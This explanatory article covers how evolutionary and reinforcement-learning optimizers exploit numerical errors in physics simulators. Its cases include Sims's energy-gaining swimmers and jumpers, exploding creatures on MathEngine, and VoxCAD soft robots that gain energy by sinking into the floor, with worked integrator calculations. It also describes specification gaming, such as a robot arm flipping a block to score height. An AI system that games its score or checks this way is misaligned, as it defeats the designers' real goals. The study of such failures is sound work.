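# Optimizers that exploit numerical errors in physics simulators

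## How a physics simulator scores a design and where its errors come from

A physics simulator, or physics engine, is a program that computes how objects move, deform or carry light, heat or force, in small approximate steps. Engineers use simulators to test robots, structures and devices before building them. An optimizer is any procedure that searches for high-scoring candidates, such as simulated evolution, reinforcement learning, a gradient method (which follows the slope of the score uphill) or a language model that proposes design code. An optimizer can test thousands of designs in a simulator in the time it takes to build one. Some of the designs it returns, called exploits, score well only because the simulator computed the physics wrongly. The term doesn't imply intention, since the search only compares scores.

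Karl Sims ran into exploits in the early 1990s while evolving virtual creatures, and for a long time afterwards researchers shared such stories mostly by word of mouth. Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked for examples on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). Not all 32 involve faulty physics, and identifying the ones that do takes some knowledge of how a simulator computes a score.

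### The search loop

All the cases share one loop. The optimizer proposes a candidate, which may be a body, a controller for a robot's motors or an arrangement of material. The simulator computes how the candidate behaves over a set period of simulated time. A scoring rule reduces the result to a number, and the optimizer keeps or adjusts the best-scoring candidates for the next round.

In evolutionary search, the candidates form a population, and researchers call the score fitness. The program copies the fittest candidates, makes small random changes to the copies, often mixes parts of two parents, and discards most of the rest. In an example from Lehman and colleagues, a legged robot's fitness is the distance it walks before it falls, so the controllers that travel farthest have the most offspring. Sims's populations typically held 300 creatures, a fifth of which survived each generation,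 and he ran each evolution for 50 to 100 generations. Each run therefore simulated more than 10,000 creatures, and he inspected only the most successful.

Reinforcement learning usually leaves the body alone and searches for a policy, a rule that picks the robot's next action from what it has sensed so far. Each step brings a reward, and training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected total. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, write that total as

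$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, \pi(b_t))\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ the state of the robot and its surroundings at step $t$, $b_t$ the robot's estimate of that state, and $R$ the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less; at $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. During training in simulation, the simulator computes every $s_t$ in the sum, so an incorrect state that brings reward raises $J$ just as a correct one would.

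### One step of the simulation

A simulator advances in time steps, often of a few milliseconds each. In each step, it computes the forces, integrates them into new velocities and positions, detects collisions, resolves the contacts and stores the results as rounded numbers. Engines differ in how they order these operations, but much the same errors can enter regardless. The *Computation* chapter of the documentation for MuJoCo, a widely used robotics engine, lists 26 stages per step, with collision detection and contact forces coming before integration.

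The forces, which include gravity, motors, springs and drag, are each computed from a formula that may be accurate at the speeds its author had in mind and wrong at others. In MuJoCo, for instance, the user can describe a damper, which should always resist motion, by a resisting force $f(v) = av + bv|v| + cv^3$ at speed $v$. With $a = 1$, $b = -3$ and $c = 1$, the resisting force is 0.071 at $v = 0.1$, but at $v = 1$ it is $-1$, so the damper pushes the joint along and adds energy. MuJoCo does not reject such coefficients, so the user has to check them.

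The integrator then turns forces into motion. The simplest rule, explicit Euler, takes the acceleration $a_t$ and the velocity $v_t$ at the start of a step of length $h$ and holds both constant until the end:

$$v_{t+h} = v_t + h\,a_t, \qquad q_{t+h} = q_t + h\,v_t$$

where $q$ is the position. Drop a ball from rest with $h = 0.01$ seconds, and in the first step it does not move at all, because its starting velocity is zero. After one simulated second it has fallen about 4.9 cm less than the correct 4.9 m. Halving the time step halves the error and doubles the computing time. Semi-implicit Euler, the standard choice in physics engines, uses the new velocity to update the position, and in this example it errs by the same amount in the other direction. For a falling ball 1% hardly matters. In other motions the error can add energy, and MuJoCo's developers warn of this for fast-spinning bodies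 with unevenly distributed mass.

Collision detection checks whether bodies touch or overlap. If it checks positions only once per step, a ball moving at 10 m/s travels 10 cm between checks with a 10-millisecond step and can pass through a thin wall. Engines also simplify shapes. MuJoCo replaces a mesh with its convex hull, the smallest shape without hollows that encloses it, so a cup modelled as a single mesh has no inside until the user splits it into convex pieces. Engines can also report contacts that don't exist. In the robot tests of *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), Nvidia's PhysX engine reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm between a can and a basket that were not touching.

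The contact solver has to stop bodies from passing through each other and apply the right friction between them. In the idealized law, two rigid bodies at a contact either push on each other or separate, never both at once. Solving that law with friction is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so engines use different approximations. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) compares the main ones and reports that some common approximations make simulations match real robots much less closely. MuJoCo uses soft contacts, in which bodies sink slightly into each other while a force pushes them apart. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) points out that in a tight assembly, a soft contact can let a part slide into place where the real part would jam.

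Finally, the computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, which causes rounding errors. These start out tiny, but any difference between two states, however small, becomes significant as the simulation runs, especially when bodies collide. Numbers can also be too large to store. In a simulation of aircraft landings that Lehman and colleagues describe, some forces overflowed to zero for this reason, and the scoring rule counted them as perfectly gentle braking.

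### Artifacts, missing physics and wrong scores

People often confuse three reasons why a high simulated score can disappoint. A numerical artifact is a simulated effect that comes from the method of computation, like the ball that passes through the wall. A missing effect is real physics that the model leaves out. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a battery whose voltage drops under a heavy load, which reduces the motors' torque. Simulators rarely include this effect, so a policy can come to depend on accelerations that the hardware cannot deliver. Such a simulator may solve its equations perfectly, but the equations leave out the battery. A misspecified objective rewards the wrong thing, even if the physics is entirely right.

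Sims's first attempts at evolving locomotion on land belong under the last heading. His creatures were jointed assemblies of blocks, and their fitness was their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snakelike motions, but evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to carry the motion further. A column that topples about its base moves its centre of mass sideways by half its height, so taller creatures travelled further without any muscle work. To prevent this, Sims first ran each simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had settled at its lowest height, and only then began to score.

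Lehman and colleagues also describe a similar problem that was harder to fix, which Peter Krcah encountered when he bred creatures to jump. He first defined fitness as the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally the winner was a tall tower that stood still. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and whichever block had started out lowest. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times better, and they were extremely tall. He couldn't explain their scores until he watched them move. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top, like a head. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot, the block being scored, high into the air.

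Neither result depended on an error in the physics, so a better integrator would not have prevented it. A real tower also falls over, and a real pole that topples head first also lifts its foot. Reinforcement learning produces the same kind of failure. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one but turned the red block upside down, because it was rewarded for the height of that block's bottom face.

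Rerunning a candidate with different simulator settings helps to tell the cases apart. *Physical AI* suggests replaying a sample of successful behaviours with a smaller time step, tighter solver tolerances or slightly altered contact settings, and discarding those that stop working. Many artifacts will fail this check. A behaviour that relies on a perfect battery will pass it but fail on hardware, while Sims's towers would pass it and also work on hardware.

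The borders between these categories are not sharp. MuJoCo's soft contacts make the computation easier, which suggests an artifact, but they also model how materials give way, and for a rubber fingertip they may be more accurate than rigid contacts. Researchers also use the terms differently. Krakovna and colleagues count exploiting simulator bugs as a kind of specification gaming, because they treat the training environment as part of the task specification, along with the reward. In their view, the bug matters less than the designer's false assumption about the simulated world. That view is reasonable for studying what designers overlook in general, but it is too coarse for finding the fault, because a misspecified objective is fixed by changing the score and an artifact by repairing the simulator.

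### The reality gap

For a given design, the reality gap is the difference between how it performs in simulation and how it performs when built. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap, written $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$ for a policy $\pi$, and use "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and the real environment. One gap can be large while the other is small. A policy that tolerates differences between the environments can perform equally well in both, while one that depends on a small flaw in the simulator can fail completely in the real environment.

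The term was already in use in the 1990s among researchers who evolved robot controllers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had warned them that programs that worked on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. They built a simulation from measurements of its motors and sensors and evolved controllers for avoiding obstacles and for driving towards a lamp. Each of the 30 runs used no noise, noise at the measured level, or noise at twice that level. They then loaded the controllers onto the real robot and judged by eye how well its behaviour matched the simulation. With realistic noise, the match was very good. Jakobi and colleagues cautioned that the Khepera is probably far easier to simulate than many other robots. The tasks also involved little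 contact, which simulators have the most trouble modelling.

An artifact or a missing effect can create a reality gap, but a misspecified objective need not create one if the score means the height or speed that the rule literally measures. The toppling tower, for example, earns its points both in simulation and in reality. *Physical AI* uses a wider definition, under which an "objective gap" arises whenever success in simulation is not real success, as when a simulated plug reaches the right depth but would not hold in its socket.

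### Why ordinary accuracy is not enough under search

A simulator can match reality closely in every test its makers run and still fail when an optimizer uses it. The way Aljalbout and colleagues define the error in a simulator's dynamics helps to see why:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \text{real}}\left[D\left(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\right)\right]$$

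$T$ gives the probabilities of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and $D$ measures how far the simulated probabilities differ from the real ones. The average runs over states and actions drawn from the real environment. An engineer who compares a recording of a real robot walking with the simulation is also sampling from the real environment. Both the average and the recording leave out situations that a simulated robot can get into but real robots never do.

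Engine developers save computation by simulating rare motions less accurately. The integrator that MuJoCo's developers recommend for most models omits part of the calculation for rotating linked bodies, partly because that part matters only at high rotational speeds, which they describe as "not common". Sims's simulator at first used a simple Euler method that worked well for typical motion, and errors built up only when creatures moved fast. According to *CENIC* (2025), which presents a more careful integrator, most robot simulators use time-stepping methods from computer graphics and games, where speed matters more than accuracy. Even without an optimizer, a dropped object or a failed grasp can cause motion too fast for these methods to simulate accurately.

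An optimizer can try designs that move in atypical ways, and because it selects the highest scores, it favors designs that the simulator overrates. Suppose a simulator scores 9,999 out of 10,000 candidates to within 1% and gives the remaining one ten times the score it deserves. The average error is still only about 1%, which would satisfy most engineers. But the search will return the overrated candidate unless an accurately scored design is nearly ten times as good as the overrated one really is. Trying more candidates makes the search more likely to find such an error. Scores that are too low mostly go unnoticed, because the search discards those candidates.

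At the start of every step, MuJoCo checks the positions and velocities for invalid or unacceptably large values and resets the simulation if it finds any. This catches severe errors, but a body that gains a little energy with each step and moves only somewhat faster than it should can stay below the limit for the whole test.

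## Evolved swimmers and jumpers that gained energy from the simulator

Unlike his toppling towers, some of Karl Sims's first swimmers gained energy from an error in the simulated physics, which made them faster. Some of the creatures he evolved for jumping also exploited an error in the physics.

### Block bodies in simulated water

In Sims's system, the search varied the size of each block, where it attached to its neighbour and how the joint between them could move. Some joints worked like hinges, while others twisted or turned freely. A creature's genes, meaning the data the program copied and mutated, were instructions for growing a body. One instruction could apply several times, so a single mutation could add a row of identical flippers. Each block also carried part of the controller, a network of simple functions such as sums, comparisons and sine waves. The network received the joint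 angles, any contact on the blocks' faces and the position of a light, and its outputs set the forces at the joints.

To simulate water, Sims turned off gravity and added drag. Each exposed surface met a resisting force proportional to its area and to the perpendicular component of its velocity, so a flipper that swept backwards pushed the body forwards. The water never moved, so there were no wakes or eddies. This was a simplification of the physics rather than a numerical artifact, and Sims considered the formula good enough for realistic-looking paddling.

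Sims scored swimmers in a ten-second test by the speed of their centre of mass, measured from the starting point so that swimming in circles wasn't rewarded. The last part of the test counted for more, so creatures that pushed off once and coasted scored lower. For jumping, he used the greatest height reached by the creature's lowest part, so the whole body had to leave the ground. Neither score depended on where the energy came from.

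The video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows the successful creatures swimming, walking, jumping, following a light or competing for a cube. Sims also released a reel of "bloopers" in which creatures scored well by methods he hadn't expected.

### Why fast twitching paid

According to Lehman and colleagues, some swimmers twitched small body parts so quickly that errors in the Euler integrator drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Researchers call the energy gained from these numerical errors "free energy," which is unrelated to the thermodynamic quantity of that name.

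A mass on a spring is enough to show where such energy comes from. The calculation below is an illustration and not Sims's own, and it assumes that his "simple" Euler method was the explicit kind. Let the mass be $m$, the spring's stiffness $k$, the distance from the rest position $x$ and the velocity $v$. The mass swings back and forth with angular frequency $\omega = \sqrt{k/m}$, which is $2\pi$ times the number of full swings per second. Its energy is

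$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}m\left(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2\right)$$

With no friction, $E$ should stay constant. One step of explicit Euler gives

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + hv, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = v - h\omega^2 x$$

Putting these into the formula for the energy gives

$$v_{\text{new}}^2 + \omega^2 x_{\text{new}}^2 = v^2 - 2h\omega^2 xv + h^2\omega^4x^2 + \omega^2x^2 + 2h\omega^2xv + h^2\omega^2v^2$$

The two terms containing $xv$ cancel, and the rest factorises:

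$$E_{\text{new}} = \left(1 + \omega^2h^2\right)E$$

The factor is greater than 1 for any step size above zero, so the energy grows at every step, regardless of the mass's position or velocity. A plot of $x$ against $v/\omega$ also shows this growth. The true motion follows a circle, but each explicit Euler step moves along the tangent, which leads outside the circle.

Durham University's *Harmonic motion* derives the same growth for a pendulum with small swings and concludes that the method must fail for this system at any step size. LibreTexts' *Forward Euler method* derives the growth differently, finding that each step multiplies the size of the swing by $|1 \pm i\omega h|$, the square of which is $1 + \omega^2h^2$.

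With a step of 0.01 seconds, the frequency makes an enormous difference:

| Angular frequency ω | Full swings per second | Energy gained per step | Energy after one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per second | 0.16 | 0.01% | 1.01 times the start |
| 10 per second | 1.6 | 1% | 2.7 times the start |
| 50 per second | 8 | 25% | about 5 billion times the start |

As long as $\omega h$ is small, the energy grows at a rate of roughly $\omega^2h$ per second. Doubling the frequency therefore quadruples the rate, while halving the time step only halves it. If the time step is shortened to suppress the error, a search that can raise the frequency can easily offset the change.

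Drag removes energy, which helps to explain why Sims's integrator worked well for ordinary motion. If drag adds an acceleration of $-\gamma v$, then over many steps explicit Euler multiplies the energy by about $1 - \gamma h + \omega^2h^2$ per step, so the mass gains energy only if $\omega^2h$ is greater than $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$ per second and the same 0.01-second step, the break-even point is $\omega = 10$. At $\omega = 50$ the mass gains 24% of its energy per step. At $\omega = 5$ it loses about 0.75% per step, and a real mass would also lose some energy, so a researcher who watched only slow paddling would see nothing wrong.

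Sims's joints contained springs, which pushed back when a part reached the limit of its movement. A swimming creature is more complicated than a mass on a spring, because its controller drives the joints and the forces keep changing. But a lighter mass on the same spring has a higher $\omega$, which would help explain why the creatures twitched small parts. In the version Sims published, a joint's maximum strength depended on the larger of the two parts it connected, so a small part on a big body could accelerate very quickly. If the earlier version had the same rule, twitching small parts was an easy way to reach high frequencies.

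The growth can't have run unchecked for long, because at 25% per step the numbers would become absurdly large within a second and the creature would fly apart. The successful swimmers presumably lost energy to the water about as fast as they gained it, or twitched only in bursts. Lehman and colleagues don't give the step size, the twitching frequency or the speeds, so nobody can check this.

### What an adaptive step changes

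An early version of Sims's system used Euler integration, but by the time he described it in 1994, it used a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg integrator. The story of the twitching swimmers comes from a collection by Lehman and colleagues. Sims is a co-author, so the account is first-hand, but it is brief and was published more than two decades after his 1994 description.

A Runge-Kutta method computes the forces at several trial points within a step, not only at the start, and combines them. At $\omega = 50$ and $h = 0.01$ seconds, the classical fourth-order Runge-Kutta rule loses about 0.02% of the energy per step, or about 2% per second, while explicit Euler gains 25% per step.

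*Low-Order Classical Runge-Kutta Formulas with Stepsize Control* (Fehlberg, 1969) combines these formulas with a way of adjusting the step length. The program evaluates the forces one extra time to get two estimates of the next state, one more accurate than the other, and uses the difference between them to estimate the error. If the error is too large, the program discards the result and tries a shorter step. If it is very small, the next step can be longer. Sims's simulator typically took one to five steps per frame of 1/30 second, so its steps usually lasted about 7 to 33 milliseconds.

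Twitching faster made the error bigger when the time step was fixed, but with an adaptive step it mostly slows the simulation, because the program takes more steps when motion is fast. In Sims's setup, this slowdown may even have put fast-twitching creatures at a disadvantage. He ran the tests in parallel on a Connection Machine CM-5 supercomputer, and to keep all the processors busy, the program began the next generation before all the tests had finished. Creatures whose tests were still running missed that round of reproduction.

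The adaptive method does not conserve energy exactly. Harvey Mudd College's *Symplectic Integrators* runs an adaptive Runge-Kutta solver on the same mass and spring for 100 units of time, about 16 full swings, and the system slowly loses energy. Tighter error limits reduce the drift but don't remove it. For a search that rewards speed, a slow loss is much less dangerous than a slow gain, since a creature that loses energy to the integrator swims worse and leaves fewer offspring. But the direction of the drift depends on the method and the motion, so a small error limit does not guarantee that creatures are prevented from gaining energy from the integrator.

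Switching to semi-implicit Euler, which uses the updated velocity to compute the new position, would also have stopped the spring's motion from growing, with much less computation. Durham University notes that the energy error then cancels out over each full swing. This works only while $\omega h$ is below 2, so a step of 0.01 seconds requires angular frequencies below 200 radians per second. Above that, the motion grows without limit, and a search that can reach such frequencies will have the same problem.

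### Jumpers launched by their own corners

Accurate integration doesn't help if the forces are wrong. Sims's jumpers exploited a bug in the code that detected and responded to collisions. When a creature brought the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the bug threw it into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare these creatures to impossibly strong grasshoppers.

In real physics, a creature cannot lift itself by striking one part of its body against another. The two parts push on each other with equal and opposite forces, so a jumper's centre of mass rises only if something outside the body, in this case the ground, pushes it up. The faulty code could have broken this rule by applying unequal forces to the two parts. It could also have driven them apart so violently that one hit the ground and sent the rest upward, in which case the collision between the parts added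 energy that did not come from the muscles. Lehman and colleagues don't say which happened.

An older account points to the first explanation. In *The Power of Simulation*, an essay about how viewers respond to Sims's creatures, the literary scholar Hayles describes some that grew paddle-like appendages and moved by hitting themselves with them. She attributes this to a bug in how the simulated world defined conservation of momentum. Her account is second-hand, and it isn't clear whether she means the same bug, but it suggests that at least one version of the simulator let a body push itself along.

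Corners are difficult for contact code to handle. When two flat faces touch, the direction to push them apart is obvious, but two touching corners don't define one, so the program has to pick one. A poor choice can push the blocks sideways or further into each other, which then requires an even larger correction in the next step. This may or may not have been what went wrong in Sims's code.

The 1994 version combined two methods for handling contacts. At high speeds it applied impulses, which change the velocities of the two bodies instantly. At low speeds it placed temporary springs between them, which pushed harder the deeper the bodies overlapped. It also shortened the time step if a new overlap exceeded a set tolerance. Blocks joined to each other always overlap a little at the joint, so the program ignored part of the smaller block's shape to let it swing freely until its far end touched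 something. Sims doesn't say which of these rules, if any, he added because of the jumpers.

The two faults can also occur together in contact springs. A contact spring has to be stiff to keep bodies from sinking into each other, and a light block on a stiff spring oscillates at a high frequency. A spring of 1,000 newtons per metre on a block of 0.1 kg has $\omega = 100$ per second. With explicit Euler and a step of 0.01 seconds, the energy would double at every step while the blocks stayed in contact.

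After Sims fixed both faults, the creatures evolved many other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. The published swimmers paddled, wagged tails or moved through the water like snakes. He reported only a few simple kinds of jumper.

Sims concluded that any bug that leaks energy, and even rounding errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He called evolution an amusing but not necessarily practical way to debug a simulator. "Inevitably" is a bit too strong, because a search can only find errors that its mutations can reach, and it keeps only those that raise the score during a test. Sims gave no example of a creature that used rounding errors, which are far smaller than the errors of explicit Euler and would need something to amplify them. His warning about energy leaks does fit his own experiments, where two separate parts of the program failed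 on two separate tasks.

He also suggested a future score that would divide distance travelled by energy consumed, to reward efficient movement. If the program counted only the work done by the muscles, this score would increase the reward for exploiting integration errors, because a creature that gained energy from them would travel far on very little muscle work.

### Rebuilding the system on a commercial engine

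Few researchers followed Sims at first, partly because the physics was so hard to program. Ray's *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets* reports that Sims called the physics the most difficult part of his project, and that it took more than 95% of the computing time. By the end of the decade, companies were selling ready-made physics engines, mainly for games. Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000 on one of these engines, made by MathEngine, where both worked at the time. They describe the work in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*.

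They kept most of Sims's design, with populations of 300 and runs of 50 to 100 generations. Each run took four to eight hours on an ordinary PC. They replaced his blocks with round-ended cylinders because the engine could check these for collisions much faster. The controller now set a target angle for each joint instead of setting the forces directly, and the joint applied a torque towards that angle, much like a damped spring. Useful movements evolved much more quickly this way.

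The time step was usually 0.05 seconds, so the engine would compute only two or three states per swing for a part that shakes eight times a second. Taylor and Massey tried to limit the forces at the joints, but some creatures still evolved movements that were too fast or forceful for the engine at that step size. Numerical errors then built up until the creature "exploded". At each step, MathEngine's constraint solver had to find the forces that held the joints together and kept the bodies apart. When it failed to converge, the integrator produced wrong velocities and the body parts flew off in random directions.

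A smaller time step would have made explosions rarer, but steps of 0.01 seconds would have required about five times as much physics computation, and a run of up to eight hours might have taken more than a day. Taylor and Massey added checks instead. The engine issued warnings when a failure was close, so they counted each creature's warnings and aborted its test once the count passed a threshold. They also stopped a test immediately if it showed signs of an explosion, such as very high velocities.

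Taylor and Massey also saved time by stopping tests of creatures that hardly moved, but this would not have caught an explosion. The score rewarded moving the centre of mass, and a body whose parts fly off at wrong velocities can move it a long way. The warning count and the velocity check stopped the test when the engine failed, so the explosions they describe were only crashes and gained the creatures nothing. Without those two checks, some explosions might have earned high fitness and become exploits.

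Taylor and Massey's other problems came from the score. Some swimmers gave one strong push at the start and drifted to a halt, which was enough to beat most of the random creatures in the early generations. The population then often got stuck, because no small mutation led from a single push to repeated strokes. Giving more weight to the end of the test, as Sims had done, helped only somewhat. Other creatures started folded up and unfolded in one direction, which moved their centre of mass without any swimming, so Taylor and Massey tried scoring the distance covered by whichever body part had moved least. Both tricks are possible in real water, where drag provides the external force, so these creatures exploited a misspecified objective and not the simulator.

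Taylor and Massey report no clear case of an exploit like that of Sims's twitching swimmers, but their checks could have missed one. A creature that caused a few warnings but stayed under the threshold kept its score, and any small gain of energy that caused no warning would have gone unnoticed. Taylor and Massey don't describe rerunning their best swimmers with a smaller time step, which could have exposed such gains.

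They later tried other software. A newer MathEngine release was much more stable, but every engine they used, including Havok, had weaknesses in some situations. Like Sims, they thought an evolutionary search would almost inevitably find these weaknesses, and they expected any similar project to need checks like theirs.

Thomas Ray, a biologist who used the same version of MathEngine, showed how easily selection can make use of an engine's failures. He wanted creatures that people would find beautiful or strange and had no interest in accurate physics, so he picked the parents of each generation by eye. One of his first creatures was a row of six flat panels with bars along both sides, which hardly moved. He bred it for more motion until one of its descendants exploded. The explosion produced more motion than anything earlier in the line, so Ray selected that creature and bred its descendants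 to last longer before they exploded.

Over successive generations the explosions came later and finally stopped. Ray named the resulting creature Ladder13. It shakes until its panels slide through one another and its parts scatter and spin, then pulls itself back together and starts again. This behaviour depends on the engine violating its joint constraints, but only by an amount the engine can recover from. Ray selected for the behaviour knowingly, so it didn't mislead anyone. But even though he judged the creatures by eye, a few at a time, selection brought the failure under control within one lineage. An automatic score for speed could favour the same kind of motion without anyone looking at it.

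The boxes that made up Ray's swimmers could also occupy the same space, because he usually left collision detection off after trying two methods that didn't work well. The drag formula still counted every face, including those hidden inside other boxes, so overlapping boxes met far more drag than their outer surface should have produced. Some of these creatures reached unnaturally high speeds, which would have counted as an exploit if Ray had been scoring speed.

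## Soft robots that moved by sinking into the floor

Taylor and Massey chose the time step themselves, but in a later experiment with soft robots, the simulator set the step for each robot according to the number of cells in its body. Evolution produced tiny robots, which the simulator ran with long steps. These robots moved across the floor using energy from badly computed collisions.

### Robots built from soft cubes

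In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) asked whether soft materials would let evolution find more complex and natural-looking bodies than Sims's rigid blocks. Each robot consisted of small cubes, called voxels, that filled part of a grid, usually 10 × 10 × 10. Two of the four materials acted as muscle, swelling and shrinking by 20% in a steady rhythm, out of phase with each other. The other two were passive, one soft and one stiff. The rhythm was the same for every robot, so the gait depended on where the cubes were.

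A small network of mathematical functions determined the arrangement of the cubes. For each position in the grid, it took the coordinates and the distance from the centre, and returned whether the position held a cube and, if so, which material the cube was made of. Mutations changed the network rather than individual cubes, so a single mutation could add a large patch of muscle or remove most of the body. If a body was in separate pieces, the program kept only the most central one.

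A robot's score was the distance its centre of mass moved over ten muscle cycles. Each experimental condition had 35 runs, each evolving 30 robots for 1,000 generations. This required roughly a million tests per condition, which was a strong reason to limit the computation in each test.

The tests ran in a simulator called VoxCAD, which models a soft body as a lattice of point masses joined by spring-like beams (Kriegman, Cappelle and colleagues, 2017, *Simulating the Evolution of Soft and Rigid-Body Robots*). Even a small robot therefore contains hundreds of these beams, and the time step has to be short enough for the fastest vibration among them.

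### Why the step depended on the body

For semi-implicit Euler and many other common integrators, the longest stable step is $2/\omega_{\max}$, where $\omega_{\max}$ is the highest angular frequency at which the model can vibrate. For a single mass $m$ attached to the ground by a spring of stiffness $k$, this gives $2\sqrt{m/k}$. In *Empirical assessment of the critical time increment*, Otsubo, O'Sullivan and Shire (2017) found that the limit for packed spheres also gets shorter as each sphere touches more neighbours. A cube inside a large robot has six neighbours, while every cube in a 2 × 2 × 2 block has only three, so it makes some sense to give larger robots a shorter step.

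VoxCAD estimated the limit with little computation. According to Lehman and colleagues, its estimate of stability fell as a robot's number of cells rose, and it shortened the time step accordingly. They don't give the formula. According to VoxCAD's user notes, the user enters the time step as a percentage of an "optimal" value, so two robots tested with the same setting could still get different steps.

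The number of cells is a poor guide to stability, however. In a straight row of equal masses joined by equal springs, the longest stable step is $1.41\sqrt{m/k}$ for two masses, $1.15\sqrt{m/k}$ for three and $1.01\sqrt{m/k}$ for ten, and it never falls below $1.00\sqrt{m/k}$. Shrinking a long row to two masses therefore lengthens the longest stable step by at most 41%. The number of cells also doesn't reflect the stiffness of the floor, which is the same for a foot that hits it whether the rest of the body has three cells or 300.

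Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, which caused the simulator to use a long time step. The lowest cells could then move from above the floor to well below it before the simulator next checked for a collision. This overlap is called a penetration. The simulator corrected it with an upward force, which gave the robot more energy than it had lost on the way down. Each time the robot came down, it sank in and got another push. Lehman and colleagues report that the robots vibrated and drifted swiftly across the ground.

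They don't explain why the vibration carried the robots sideways. A slightly lopsided body can turn up-and-down shaking into forward motion, like a toy with a vibrating motor on slanted bristles. That part of the gait may have been physically realistic, with only the energy coming from the simulator's error, as it did when the corners of Sims's jumpers collided.

### How much energy one step can add

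A single foot hitting a springy floor is enough to estimate the size of the effect. The numbers below are an illustration, not VoxCAD's settings. Let the foot have mass $m$ and downward speed $v$, let the floor push back like a spring of stiffness $k$, and ignore gravity during the brief contact. Suppose the foot is exactly at the surface when a step of length $h$ begins. The floor isn't pushing yet, so a simple integrator moves the foot to a depth of $vh$ at full speed. The floor spring now holds an energy of $\tfrac{1}{2}k(vh)^2$ that nothing has paid for. As a fraction of the foot's kinetic energy, this is

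$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}k(vh)^2}{\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2} = \frac{kh^2}{m}$$

The speed cancels out of the fraction. For a 10 g foot and a floor with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the fraction is 1 with a time step of 1 millisecond and 4 with a time step of 2 milliseconds.

A real foot landing on this floor at 0.5 m/s would slow down as it sank and stop at a depth of 0.5 mm. With the 2-millisecond step, the simulated foot reaches 1 mm without slowing. The floor then pushes with 10 newtons, which accelerates the foot upwards at 1,000 m/s². If the program uses semi-implicit Euler, it applies that force for a whole step and changes the velocity by 2 m/s, from 0.5 m/s downwards to 1.5 m/s upwards. The foot leaves the floor at three times its landing speed, with nine times the kinetic energy.

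The same calculation for other steps gives the following results:

| Time step | kh²/m | Kinetic energy after the bounce, semi-implicit Euler | Kinetic energy after the bounce, explicit Euler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 0.01 | about the same as before | 1.4 times |
| 1 ms | 1 | the same as before | 16 times |
| 2 ms | 4 | 9 times | 121 times |

The errors of semi-implicit Euler cancel only over a full oscillation, but a floor can't pull, so the foot leaves before the cancellation is complete. With a time step of 2 milliseconds, the foot's exit speed also depends on when it lands within the step. A foot that lands partway through a time step sinks less by the end of it, and can leave at anywhere from a third to three times its landing speed. Averaged over all possible timings, the foot leaves with 3.4 times the kinetic energy it landed with. Selection favours robots whose rhythm happens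 to produce landings that gain more energy than this average.

Better integrators reduce the gain for short steps. Hanley and O'Sullivan (2016), in *Analytical study of the accuracy of discrete element simulations*, worked out the error in the first step of a collision for velocity-Verlet, a method that many simulations of sand and grain use. For two equal spheres with a spring contact, the false energy is

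$$\epsilon = \frac{k^2v^2h^4}{4m}$$

Their version for unequal masses, applied to a foot hitting an immovable floor, gives a gain of $\tfrac{1}{4}(kh^2/m)^2$ of the kinetic energy. With the same foot and floor, that is 25% at 1 millisecond and, again, 400% at 2 milliseconds. Halving the step divides the error by 16. Hanley and O'Sullivan caution against estimating the total error by multiplying the error of one step by the number of steps, because errors in a long simulation depend on the path it takes.

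Lehman and colleagues don't report the length of VoxCAD's time steps or the robots' speed, so we don't know how much energy each landing added. Damping presumably absorbed much of it, since the robots vibrated instead of flying off.

### A design that controlled the accuracy of its own test

Most simulators are less accurate for some designs than for others. In this case, though, the design also determined how carefully the simulator tested it. Suppose the score $S$ depends on some feature $d$ of the design and on the time step $h$, which itself depends on $d$. Treating $d$ as a quantity that can vary smoothly, the effect of changing it is

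$$\frac{dS}{dd} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial d} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial h}\,\frac{dh}{dd}$$

The first term is the effect of the new design at an unchanged time step. The second is the effect of computing the physics more or less accurately, which would be zero if every design had the same step. The search responds to the sum, so when a robot lost a few cells and scored higher, the score alone couldn't show whether the smaller body walked better or the longer step had added energy.

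A fixed time step would not have removed every error, as Sims's twitching swimmers showed. Adaptive steps aren't necessarily a mistake either. Sims's Fehlberg integrator also varied the step, but it did so using an estimate of the error, while VoxCAD used the number of cells instead. VoxCAD's rule may have worked well for the bodies its developers had in mind, but evolution found bodies with few cells and large errors.

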